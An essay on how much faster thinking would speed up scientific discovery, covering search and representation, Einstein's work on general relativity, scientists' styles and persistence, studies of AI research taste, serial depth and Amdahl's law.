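Herbert Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell described problem solving as a search through possible steps. The earlier example had ten choices at each step. With b choices and d steps, there are b^d paths to try. Someone who works S times as fast can try S × b^d paths in the same time. Setting this equal to b^(d + x) and taking logarithms gives the number of further steps that the extra speed buys:

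x = log S / log b

| Choices per step | 1,000 times as fast | 1 million times as fast | 1 billion times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 more steps | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 35 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.8 |

A chess player has roughly 35 legal moves to choose from in the middle of a game, so a player who checked every line of play could look fewer than four moves further ahead with a million-fold speed-up. Knowledge instead reduces the number of choices the player considers at each move. There are about 2.8 × 10^15 sequences of ten moves with 35 choices at each move, but only 59,049 with three. In a search ten moves deep, considering only three choices at each move therefore saves as much time as thinking 47 billion times as fast, provided that the right move is always among the three.

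Some improvements need hardly any knowledge of the game. Alpha-beta pruning, which had to be invented only once, lets a program skip lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow. If each position has b legal moves and the program searches d moves ahead, pruning reduces the number of positions it examines from about b^d to about b^(d/2) at best, so the same computer can search up to twice as far ahead.

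In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon saw no reason to think that AI would need new kinds of technique for vague, open-ended problems. In his view, a problem seems vague when the solver works one step at a time and has a vast memory of potentially relevant information. Under the formula, such a memory can slow the search, because every fact that might be relevant is another option to try. Knowledge therefore shortens the search only if the solver also has some sense of what to ignore.

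### Chance combinations

Dean Keith Simonton, the psychologist behind the equal-odds rule, has a theory in which creative ideas begin as chance combinations of mental elements. Arthur Jensen objected that there are far too many combinations. The letters of the word "permutation" alone have 11!, or 39,916,800, orderings, so somebody who tried one a second might need a year and three months to find the right one. (Jensen overlooked that the word has two t's, which halves the number of different orderings.)

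At a billion orderings a second, trying all 11! orderings of Jensen's word takes 0.04 seconds, so a fast enough mind could ignore the objection in this case. The objection would hold for a slightly longer word, because at the same speed 20 elements would take about 77 years and 25 would take nearly 500 million years.

Simonton replies that selection guides the process. The thinker keeps promising combinations and discards the rest, and some combinations are more likely to come up than others. How much this helps depends on what the thinker can judge. If they can recognise only the finished answer, they still have to find it by chance. But if they can tell whether each letter is in the right place, they need at most 11 tries for the first letter, ten for the second and so on, for a total of 66. Twenty letters would take at most 210 tries. Scientists sometimes get feedback like this, for example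 when a half-built model explains half of the data, but a nearly correct theory can also fail as badly as one that is far from correct.

Jensen also pointed out that people can't produce random sequences even when they try. This counts against a theory of pure chance, but it is compatible with a biased search, and the bias may be what makes the search work. Jones observes that cooks and rocket engineers both make new combinations, but they usually start with different ingredients.

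### The mutilated chessboard

A change of representation can remove the search altogether. Suppose that somebody cuts two opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares that remain. The obvious approach is to start placing dominoes. There are 12,988,816 ways to cover even the intact board, and about 5 × 10^16 ways to cover a 12 by 12 board, so trying every arrangement soon becomes hopeless as the board gets bigger. The standard solution is much shorter:

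1. Neighbouring squares have different colours, so each domino covers one black square and one white one.
2. Thirty-one dominoes therefore cover 31 squares of each colour.
3. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the damaged board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.
4. The dominoes can't cover it.

The same argument works on a board a million squares wide.

The computer scientist John McCarthy saw this as a test for AI. In *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures*, McCarthy (1964) conjectured that the problem would be very difficult for programs, because the colouring argument doesn't translate easily into the logical language they used. He later called a solution creative if it involves concepts that appear neither in the problem nor in the general knowledge surrounding it.

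In a later note on *A tough nut for proof procedures*, McCarthy recalled that Shmuel Winograd had offered a proof without colours and called it non-creative, which set off a contest to find the least creative proof. Marvin Minsky's entry went through the board diagonal by diagonal. The diagonal next to a missing corner has two squares, and the dominoes covering them must both extend into the next diagonal, which has three squares. That leaves one square there, whose domino extends into the diagonal of four, and so on. The number of dominoes crossing to the next diagonal goes 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 3. So dominoes from each side cover three of the eight squares on the long diagonal, and two squares stay bare. (All the squares on each of these diagonals have the same colour, so Minsky was using the colours in disguise.)

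McCarthy was right about at least one kind of program. Michael Alekhnovich later proved that with resolution, a standard method of automated proof, the shortest possible proof grows exponentially with the size of the board. But according to the encyclopedia article *Mutilated chessboard problem*, short proofs exist if the program can introduce additional variables. These variables define something that the original statement leaves out. On a large enough board, such a new concept saves more work than any fixed increase in speed could.

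Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon studied how people find the colouring idea in *In Search of Insight* (1990). One graduate student in chemical engineering spent 18 hours on the problem and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it. Kaplan and Simon gave each person a board that was blank, had coloured squares, or had alternate squares labelled "black" and "pink" or "bread" and "butter". People with the bread-and-butter board solved the problem about twice as fast as people with the blank one and needed fewer hints. People expect colours on a chessboard and easily ignore them, but they wonder why "bread" and "butter" are there.

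Kaplan and Simon concluded that people who give up on placing dominoes start to search for a new representation, and that it helps to notice what stays the same from one failure to the next. In this case, whenever someone places 30 dominoes, the two squares left over have the same colour. Greater speed would help with this second search too, since a faster student would at least give up on placing dominoes sooner. Knowledge also helps. The encyclopedia article cites a 2019 study by Merim Bilalić and colleagues, who found that chess experts did better on the problem than other people but had less of an "aha!" experience.

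### Methods for recasting a problem

Kaplan and Simon supplied the "bread" and "butter" labels, but scientists usually have to come up with new representations themselves, and one way is by analogy. The psychologist Dedre Gentner argues that good analogies match the relations between things, not their appearance, and has studied how Johannes Kepler used them. Kepler wanted to know why planets further from the sun move more slowly, and suspected that the sun exerted some power over them. He compared this power to light, which also leaves the sun, gets weaker with distance and has no visible effect until it strikes something. He also looked for places where the comparison failed. For example, an eclipse can block the sun's light from a planet, but it doesn't stop the planet moving. Kepler wrongly thought that the sun's power pushed the planets around their orbits, but the analogy made him look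 for a physical cause.

Gentner and her colleagues wrote a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, that takes two descriptions and finds the best match between their relations. Critics objected that the programmers had done the hard part by deciding which relations to include in the descriptions.

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on the meetings of molecular biology laboratories and found that the scientists used analogies constantly, nearly all of them to other organisms or closely related experiments. Two laboratories had the same problem with proteins sticking to a filter. The first, whose members had varied backgrounds, solved it during a meeting by comparing it with problems they had met elsewhere. The second, whose members were all experts on the bacterium *E. coli*, took weeks of trial and error. One pair of laboratories doesn't prove much, but it does show how a wider stock of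 knowledge can shorten a search.

Axiomatization means reducing a subject to a short list of assumptions and setting aside what its terms originally meant. In 1933 Andrei Kolmogorov did this for probability, treating the chance of an event much like the area of a region, so that mathematicians could apply existing results about areas to chance. Given the axioms, a program can derive consequences indefinitely. It is harder to say how a program should choose axioms that connect two subjects.

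In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Pólya listed questions for people who are stuck, such as whether they know a related problem or can solve a smaller one. Trying a smaller case is easy to automate, and it works well on the mutilated chessboard. A 2 by 2 board without its opposite corners has two squares left, which have the same colour and touch only at a point, so a domino can't cover them. Looking for a related problem is harder to automate, because the program needs a library of problems and a way to tell which are related.

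The most mechanical method is the astronomer Fritz Zwicky's morphological box, which lists the features of a possible solution and several options for each. The user then considers every combination. Six features with five options each give 15,625 combinations, which a computer can list in an instant. Twenty features give about 10^14, because the number of combinations grows exponentially, as in the b^d problem. The box also contains only the features somebody thought to include. If the rows for the chessboard problem are the positions and directions of the dominoes, no combination of them will include colour.

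A machine can follow fixed rules to match two descriptions, derive consequences from axioms, shrink a problem or fill in a box, and extra speed would help with all of these. The rules don't determine which descriptions, axioms or features to start from, but AI models that have learned from a great many human examples can now suggest them. *AI in Science*, an economics paper, starts from the premise that AI is a better way to search through combinations and that human judgement is indispensable for inferring explanations from sparse data, but it doesn't demonstrate this.

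### Einstein and general relativity

Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, doesn't allow anything to travel faster than light, but in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance. In 1907, Einstein took a less obvious approach to this conflict than looking for a new formula for the force. He realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. This led to the equivalence principle, which holds that no experiment inside a small closed room can show whether the room is standing on the ground or accelerating through empty space.

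The equivalence principle made some hard questions easy, such as whether gravity bends light. In an accelerating room, the floor rises while a beam of light crosses, so the beam appears to curve downwards. The principle implies that the same must happen in a room on the ground. In 1911 Einstein used this approach to calculate how far the sun should bend starlight, and got half the value that his final theory gives.

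By 1912 Einstein could see that the geometry had to change as well. On a spinning disc, a ruler laid along the rim contracts because it is moving lengthwise, but a ruler laid along the radius doesn't, so the circumference is no longer π times the diameter. Einstein didn't know the mathematics for this and asked for help from Marcel Grossmann, an old classmate who had become a professor of geometry in Zurich. Grossmann found it in the work of Bernhard Riemann, who had died before Einstein was born, and of the Italian mathematicians Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita. In this mathematics, ten numbers at each point define distances and times in curved spacetime, and Einstein had to find the equations that relate those numbers to matter.

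In the winter of 1912–13, Einstein wrote equations in his notebook that were very close to the final equations of general relativity, but he rejected them because he wrongly thought they didn't agree with Newton's theory where gravity is weak. In 1913 he and Grossmann published different equations, which held only in some coordinate systems, and Einstein then came up with an argument that no acceptable equations could hold in all of them. He and Michele Besso also checked the 1913 theory against the orbit of Mercury, which turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain, and got only 18. Einstein kept the theory for two more years. In the autumn of 1915 he found that it also failed for rotating systems, returned to the approach he had abandoned, and got 43 for Mercury. A week later, on 25 November, he presented the final equations.

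Einstein spent little of this time waiting for new data, so he might have finished much sooner if he had worked faster, at least if Grossmann and Besso had been able to keep up. But he had nearly the right equations almost three years early, and he rejected them because of a mistaken test.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Einstein's Speed*, argues that Einstein succeeded by using evidence more effectively than other people. In Yudkowsky's account, Einstein had almost no data about gravity except Mercury's orbit, which he apparently used only at the end. Instead, he worked out what the known laws of physics had in common and asked what law of gravity would fit the pattern. On this view, Einstein's sense of what physical laws are like left him far fewer theories to consider, just as a chess master's chunks narrow the options.

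The calculation with Besso shows that Mercury played a part in Einstein's work earlier than Yudkowsky thought. In November 1915 Einstein told the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that the figure of 18 was one of his reasons for giving up the old theory. Yudkowsky also writes that Einstein made no mistakes that required further experimental evidence to correct. That may be strictly true, since astronomers had known about the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit since 1859, but it gives little idea of how long he spent on the wrong equations.

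Other accounts give more credit to Einstein's predecessors and rivals. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had found much of the mathematics of special relativity by 1905, and somebody else would probably have completed it within a few years. Hermann Minkowski then introduced the idea of four-dimensional spacetime. In November 1915 the mathematician David Hilbert was also close to the equations of general relativity, but he was working on the problem as Einstein had posed it, after hearing him lecture that summer. Physicists had known the central piece of evidence, that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate, since Galileo, but had mostly treated it as a coincidence. This supports Yudkowsky's main claim, although Einstein needed other people's mathematics to use what he had noticed.

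It is less clear that anyone could learn to do the same. Einstein's own descriptions may not help much, since he said "I very rarely think in words at all", in a passage quoted by Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks. Yudkowsky guesses that a one-in-a-million level of g would be enough, which would have meant at least six thousand potential Einsteins in 2008, but he calls this a random number. He also warns that people remember those who reasoned from little evidence and turned out to be right. A commenter asked what percentage of the scientists who tried Einstein's method had been right, and nobody gave a figure. Einstein himself spent most of his last thirty years looking for a theory that would unite gravity and electromagnetism. He had far more mathematics to work with than in 1912, but he never found one.

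## Intellectual style, choice of problems and persistence

Einstein had plenty of time, knowledge and determination in his last thirty years. He may have picked the wrong problem, a unified theory, or picked it too early, since physicists then knew little about two of the forces it would have to cover. Scientists with similar abilities pick very different problems and approach them differently, and people have been sorting them into types for more than a century.

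### Types of scientist

In *Grosse Männer* ("Great Men", 1909), the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald divided great scientists into romantics, whose minds react quickly, and classicists, whose minds react slowly. By his account, romantics start young, publish a lot and inspire students, while classicists polish a few works for years and often dislike teaching. He classed the chemist Justus von Liebig, whose laboratory trained a generation of chemists, as a romantic, and the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz as a classicist.

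A typology is more than a description if it predicts something that its author didn't use to sort people. Ostwald's could do this, because it implies that quick people peak early and attract students. But he judged quickness from the same biographies that told him about the early work and the students, and nobody ever timed Liebig pressing a button. (If Ostwald was right that slow minds can be among the greatest, a quick mind isn't essential to great science.)

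In *Birds and Frogs* (2009), the physicist Freeman Dyson sorted mathematicians by what they enjoy. Birds look for concepts that unify distant parts of mathematics, while frogs solve particular problems one at a time. Dyson called himself a frog and said von Neumann was one too. He argued that mathematics needs both, and he offered no test for telling them apart.

In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), Timothy Gowers asked mathematicians whether the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, or the point of understanding mathematics is to get better at solving problems. Most would see some truth in both, but theory-builders lean towards the first and problem-solvers towards the second. Gowers also argued that different subjects suit different leanings. Algebraic number theory requires mastering a great deal of theory, while much of the accumulated wisdom in graph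 theory consists of rules of thumb, such as trying a random example when a structure seems to need to be spread out evenly. A mathematician's apparent style may therefore partly reflect the field.

None of the three showed that scientists fall into two clusters rather than somewhere along a line.

### Hardy and Ramanujan

G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan were very different mathematicians. Hardy had the best training in England and insisted on proofs. Ramanujan's first letter to him, in 1913, contained pages of formulas without proofs, and Hardy and his colleague J. E. Littlewood needed several hours to decide that the writer was a genius and not a fraud.

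Hardy rated natural mathematical ability out of 100, giving himself 25, Littlewood 30, David Hilbert 80 and Ramanujan 100. Arthur Jensen also reports a second scale, for contributions to mathematics, on which Hardy gave himself 35, Ramanujan 85 and Carl Friedrich Gauss 100. Jensen concluded that Hardy was seemingly an overachiever and Ramanujan an underachiever, though he pointed out that Ramanujan died very young. The ratings are weak evidence, because Hardy's colleagues thought him too modest and RIOT IQ's *What Was Srinivasa Ramanujan's IQ?* traces the ability ratings to an anecdote that the mathematician Paul Erdős told. Still, if Hardy meant them seriously, he thought that somebody with a quarter of Ramanujan's talent could contribute about 40% as much.

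Their best-known joint work concerned partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum. The number 4 has five of them: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. For large n, Hardy and Ramanujan showed that the number of partitions is roughly

e^(π√(2n/3)) / (4n√3)

For n = 100, this formula gives about 199 million, while the correct number is 190,569,292. Hardy and Ramanujan then found a series of corrections so accurate that eight terms came within 0.004 of the number of partitions of 200, which is 3,972,999,029,388. Littlewood recalled that Ramanujan had insisted such an accurate formula must exist. Proving it took methods that Hardy knew and Ramanujan didn't, and MacTutor credits the result to Ramanujan's insight and Hardy's mastery of the theory.

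Ramanujan's insight could also mislead him. His formula for counting prime numbers was much less accurate than he believed, and Hardy blamed the mistake on gaps in Ramanujan's education.

The typologies don't add much here. Ramanujan might be a frog because he loved particular formulas. He might also be a romantic because he was quick and started young, although he doesn't fit that type completely, since he left no school of students. Neither label explains why he expected an almost exact formula for partitions.

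### Jensen on creative thinking

Jensen thought that creative thinking begins with fluency, the ability to produce a flow of relevant ideas and play with them. It also takes what the psychologist Hans Eysenck called a wide relevance horizon, a sense that many different things bear on the problem. The thinker also has to suspend criticism for a while. Charles Darwin, for instance, occasionally ran what he called "fool's experiments" to test ideas that most people would have dismissed at once.

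William Shockley, who by then had about a hundred patents, gave Jensen a similar account of his own success. He said he could produce many hypotheses without worrying much about whether they were plausible, and then worked harder than most people would to make a zany idea feasible. Some of his most fruitful ideas were physically impossible in their first form.

Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, told Jensen that about 80% of the chemist Linus Pauling's ideas were wrong, but that the other 20% were so important that it was a mistake to ignore any of his hunches. One of the wrong ideas was a model of DNA with three strands instead of two. Still, being right one time in five is a very good rate. At Gilman's research centre, about one casual idea in a thousand led to a commercially significant invention. Pauling had presumably discarded many bad ideas before Crick could hear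 them.

A computer can easily provide fluency and suspended criticism, because it can list a thousand ideas without rejecting any. A wide relevance horizon takes more computation, because it adds options at each step of the search. Without some way of narrowing those options, a mind with a very wide horizon would spend most of its time on unproductive ones.

Dean Keith Simonton writes in Scientific American that getting lost is normal. He quotes Helmholtz, who compared himself to a climber who doesn't know the mountain, often has to turn back, and discovers at the top that there was an easy road. A faster climber would recover from wrong turns sooner, but finding the easy road at the start depends on how the problem is represented. Helmholtz said he would have needed to be clever enough to find the right starting point.

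### Scientists' personalities

In a 1998 meta-analysis of decades of personality studies, the psychologist Gregory Feist found that scientists were roughly half a standard deviation more conscientious than other people. More creative scientists scored about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations higher than less creative ones on openness to new experience and on extraversion, mainly in the sense of being confident and dominant.

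Those differences are modest. With a gap of 0.35 standard deviations, a randomly chosen creative scientist would be more open than a randomly chosen less creative one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. It is also unclear whether these traits lead to success or result from it, since success tends to make people confident.

Jensen gave personality a much larger role. In his formula for genius, he equated creativity with psychoticism, a trait that Eysenck measured by questionnaire. High scorers tend to be cold, egocentric, impulsive and tough-minded, without necessarily being mentally ill. Simonton reports that extremely creative artists and high-impact psychologists score high on it. But he also reports that highly eminent scientists score as withdrawn, solemn, precise and critical on a different questionnaire, which is hard to reconcile with being impulsive or suspending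 criticism.

Selcuk Acar and Mark Runco pooled 32 studies in 2012 and found an average correlation of 0.16 between psychoticism and creativity, so one accounts for under 3% of the variance in the other. In 2019 an enquiry at King's College London judged 26 papers that Eysenck wrote with Ronald Grossarth-Maticek to be unsafe, and journals have since retracted more than a dozen. Those papers were about personality and fatal illness, so they don't bear directly on creativity, but they are a good reason to rely on other people's measurements. The remaining evidence shows a weak link, mostly with scores on creativity tests, which falls far short of Jensen's equation.

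Simonton describes a more promising version from Shelley Carson and her colleagues at Harvard. They found that creative achievement is associated with letting in apparently irrelevant ideas and with high intelligence and working memory, which may help people use those ideas.

### Choosing what to work on

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, gave some of the best-known advice on choosing problems in a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*. He used to ask the chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were. Later he asked which of them they were working on, and then why they weren't working on the others. (They soon stopped welcoming him at their table.)

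Hamming called a problem "important" only if there was a reasonable line of attack on it. He excluded antigravity, which would be enormously valuable, because nobody knows how to start on it. He said that great scientists keep ten or twenty problems in mind and drop everything else when a way into one of them turns up. Much of the skill therefore lies in noticing that a new method fits an old problem. A program could compare every new paper with thousands of open problems, which no person has time to do, but it would still have to recognise when a method fits a problem.

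Most scientists choose problems more cautiously than Hamming advised. Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans (2015) used millions of biomedical abstracts to see whether papers returned to known relationships between chemicals or proposed new ones. Papers that proposed new relationships, the riskier choice, were rare. They were more likely to have a high impact, but not by enough to make up for the risk of having nothing to publish.

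Suppose a safe project always yields a paper worth 10 points, while a risky one has a one-in-four chance of yielding a paper worth 30 and otherwise yields nothing. The risky project is worth 7.5 points on average, so a scientist who wants a steady career should avoid it. But if prizes go only to papers worth 30, nobody who plays safe will ever win one. Foster and his colleagues found that prizewinners' records are consistent with occasional gambles. But prizewinners are the people whose gambles succeeded, so their records are poor evidence of how gambling turns out for other scientists.

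Scientists' willingness to take risks also seems to depend on their funding. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives several years of freedom and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished biologists on ordinary government grants. The institute's biologists produced many more hits and also more flops.

Advances in AI have made it harder to tell which problems have a reasonable line of attack. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, wrote in September that AI tools have flattened the differences in difficulty in many areas of mathematics, and that there is no clear boundary between what AI can and can't do. Tao (2026) argues that a promising problem has become the "scarce and precious resource", and that even a rumour that someone is working on one can set off a rush to solve it with AI.

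Choosing a problem takes more than forecasting, because it also involves deciding what is worth knowing. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, complains that mathematicians keep asking what will happen to their subject, as if they were spectators, and urges them to ask what they want to happen. A machine might predict perfectly which theorems will be cited most without answering that question.

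### Persistence

Jensen thought of persistence as a kind of mental energy that people can't switch on at will. He told of Isaac Newton going down to the cellar to fetch wine for his dinner guests and staying there to write an equation in the dust on a keg. He suggested uric acid, which resembles caffeine, as a chemical cause. One study found a correlation of 0.37 between the level of uric acid in professors' blood and how much they published.

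Computers don't need such a stimulant. A program can run for a year at the same rate throughout, without the boredom, lost grants or desire to be with their children that can interrupt scientists' work.

Hamming claimed that someone who works 10% more than an equally able colleague will produce more than twice as much, because knowledge grows like compound interest. If the extra work raises the growth rate by 10%, the harder worker becomes twice as productive as the colleague only once the colleague's own productivity has grown about a thousandfold. But a machine that runs around the clock works far more than 10% longer than a person.

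Tireless work still requires someone to judge when to stop. Suppose that a researcher's methods have a 50% chance of being able to solve a problem at all, and that if they can, each month of work has a 10% chance of solving it. At the start, the chance of success in the coming month is 5%. After a year of failure it is about 2%, and after two years it is 0.7%, because each failed month makes it less likely that the methods can work. By then the researcher should have moved on, unless the problem is far more valuable than the alternatives. Persistence alone doesn't distinguish Andrew Wiles, who spent seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem before announcing a proof, from Einstein, who spent thirty on a unified theory without finding one.

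Early AI research systems could keep working but often stopped finding better ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models propose ways to improve the training of a small model, tested the proposals automatically, and fed the results back for ten rounds. On one task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 69.4% accuracy in the second round, just above the best student's result in a Stanford course, and then stopped improving. On another, the best recipe cut a training run from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, while the human record was 2.1. Of the three models tested, only Claude 4.5 Opus clearly kept improving with more rounds.

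They also trained a model on the results. This improved its average idea but not its best one, which is the only one that matters for a discovery. The best idea didn't improve because the model settled on a few simple ideas that reliably worked.

Newer models keep improving their solutions for longer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models up to 40 hours on a graphics chip to solve machine-learning problems. After the thirtieth hour, 21% of runs by GPT-5, from 2025, still improved, compared with 43% of runs by the 2026 model Fable 5.1. Older models tended to spend the rest of their time adjusting the settings of their first solution.

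### Machine ideas against human ones

*TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring research taste in language models, divides it into strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. Most of the experiments so far concern ideas for research on a given topic, which fall between the two.

In 2024 Chenglei Si and two colleagues at Stanford asked over a hundred language-processing researchers to write research ideas or to rate them without knowing whether a person or a program had written them. The program generated thousands of ideas on each topic and submitted those it ranked highest. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the raters gave the program's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

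In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from the first study. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the work and wrote up the results for blind review.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas before | Machine ideas before | Human ideas after | Machine ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
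| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The scores of the machine's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. It is less certain that the machine's ideas ended up worse, since the final differences aren't significant when each idea counts once. Part of the fall may come from selection, because a program that picks the most convincing of thousands of ideas will tend to pick ones that sound better than they are. The program also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that is now far behind current models.

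In *IdeaTaste*, a much larger comparison published in November, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then checked how well the proposals anticipated the papers people published in 2026. The proposals matched those papers at only 18% of the rate at which the papers matched one another. The models did best at anticipating the problems and the reasons for studying them, but almost never arrived at the same method or research plan.

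But a model can match what people publish without having good taste. A proposal as original as relativity would have matched nothing. In this study, Llama 4 Scout matched the largest number of human ideas but got the worst ratings from human reviewers, who didn't know where the documents came from.

The reviews are therefore more informative than the matching. On a scale of 0 to 100, reviewers gave the proposals 50 for expected success and the human papers 71, but the gap for presentation was only four points. Proposals with no human counterpart scored lowest, at 47, which suggests that most of them weren't brilliant ideas that others had missed. But the published papers had an advantage, because ideas that fail in the laboratory seldom become papers. Reviewers also judged 86% of the proposals to be machine-written, so the blinding was imperfect. The six models included small, cheap ones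 such as Claude Haiku 4.5 but none of the leading ones.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested leading models on tactical taste. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second model wrote all the code. For comparison, they hired 24 experts, at least two for each of eight problems, and used the best human attempt at each. The experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% range 1.15 to 4.4), and a run by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. In 2024, the ratio for the model o1 was only 0.07.

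A model that labelled 540 of the solutions found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' solutions had none either, so by this measure they were no more original than the machine's. The experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

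Jaffe and Sherburn also supplied the problems and a quick way to score solutions. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. They didn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving.

### Whether more computation or data improves taste

Strong models predict an experiment's result better when they reason longer first. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how much each of 269 changes to a program would raise or lower its score. Opus 5.5's predictions shared 35% of their variance with the results at its lowest reasoning setting and 49% at its highest. Under a simple bell-curve model, the square root of that share is the fraction of the best idea's gain that someone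 would get by always running the top-ranked idea, which is about 59% at the lowest setting and 70% at the highest. Two weaker models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, hardly improved however long they reasoned.

Jaffe and Sherburn saw something similar when they made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments. It searched the literature more widely, wrote down predictions and decided in advance when to abandon an experiment. The estimated gain was a factor of 1.38 at 53% higher cost, but the 95% range was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

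When Zhong and colleagues increased the number of proposals from two of their models up to 17-fold, the match with human research rose slowly and levelled off far below the human level. The models kept producing the same kinds of proposals.

More training data seems to help models predict what other scientists will value. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers, each pair matched by field and year, to predict which paper had more citations. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the data doubled, and one model went from 70% to 83%. (An answer counted only if it was correct with the papers in either order, so random guessing would score 25%.) Larger models also did better, but the gains shrank as size increased. In one family, accuracy after training was 62% at 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers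 in a model), 73% at 3 billion, 80% at 14 billion and 82% at 32 billion.

The gains persisted on papers from 2025, after the training data ended, and on pairs of papers linked to the same professor, so the models hadn't just learned to recognise famous names or well-known older papers. *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) predicted citations over five years using only titles, abstracts and dates, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the actual citations.

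Tong and colleagues then used their judge to train a second model to propose ideas. Its ideas beat those of the untrained version about 80% of the time, but other language models made the comparison, and nobody carried the ideas out. The Stanford experiment shows how much can change when ideas are carried out. Language models are also unreliable at assessing proposals. According to Zhong and colleagues, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the models rate unsound proposals as sound.

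General ability doesn't automatically bring this kind of judgement. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are excellent at other tasks, did about as well as chance. With 92 pairs, each figure could be off by ten points. The researchers themselves agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that people or models could form a considered opinion with so little effort.

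A model that predicted citations perfectly would still reflect the profession's collective taste, which is sometimes wrong about exceptional work. Before Ramanujan wrote to Hardy, he had sent his formulas to two other Cambridge mathematicians, and neither offered to help him.

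## What faster thought alone would add

Hardy and Littlewood needed several hours to judge Ramanujan's letter. Thinking a thousand times faster, they would have needed about ten seconds, but the letter would still have taken two weeks to get from Madras to Cambridge. The gain from faster thought therefore depends on how much of the work is thinking. It also depends on whether the thinker would eventually have solved the problem at normal speed.

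### Serial depth

Discoveries often have to come in a particular order. Nobody could have invented the transistor until somebody had discovered electricity and told them about it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses the term "serial causal depth" for the number of events in a process that must happen one after another, regardless of how many others happen in parallel.

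Yudkowsky argues that serial depth is what mainly separates the technology of the twenty-first century from that of the eleventh. People's genes had changed little, if at all, but a thousand years had given discoveries time to build on one another. (The world also had more than twenty times as many people by the end of the period, so depth can't be the whole explanation.)

A puzzle that the cryptographer Ron Rivest set in 1999 is an almost pure case of serial depth. The task is to start with 2, square it, divide by a very large number that Rivest published and keep the remainder, then do the same to the remainder, about 80 trillion times in all. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a million computers would be no quicker than one. Rivest expected the job to take 35 years, but a programmer called Bernard Fabrot finished it in 2019, after three and a half years on an ordinary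 processor. A faster processor would have helped Fabrot, but far less than knowing the two primes that Rivest had multiplied to make the large number. Anyone who knows them, as Rivest did, can skip nearly all of the squarings and get the answer almost at once.

A neuron fires around a hundred times a second, so whatever a person does in one second takes at most a hundred or so consecutive steps, although billions of neurons work in parallel. Yudkowsky calculates that if people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, the conversation would be about 10^12 remarks long. A processor from 2013 performs about 10^14 consecutive steps in a day, but each step does much less than a remark. If a program needed a billion consecutive steps for each thought, it would produce about 100,000 thoughts a day, only slightly more than a person who has one every second.

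Despite these figures, Yudkowsky doubted that faster hardware would be a key source of continuing improvement in AI, and expected better algorithms to matter more. Processors had barely become faster at consecutive steps since 2004. New chips require factories, whereas a program can rewrite itself or spread to computers that already exist. A better algorithm may also need fewer steps, which makes thought faster on the same hardware.

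Yudkowsky guesses in a footnote that the changes in his thinking between 1997 and 2013 amounted to about twenty days of sequential thought, or perhaps much less. If so, someone who had only the necessary thoughts would have got there about 290 times sooner without thinking any faster. This is a guess about one person, though the earlier search formula supports the same conclusion. However, most of these arguments are about which improvements will come first and most easily, so they don't show that speed would be of little use to a mind that already had it.

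### How much of research is thinking

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) gives the usual formula, which works equally well for research. Let f be the share of research time that goes on thinking, and suppose that thought runs S times faster while everything else takes as long as before. Then

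overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

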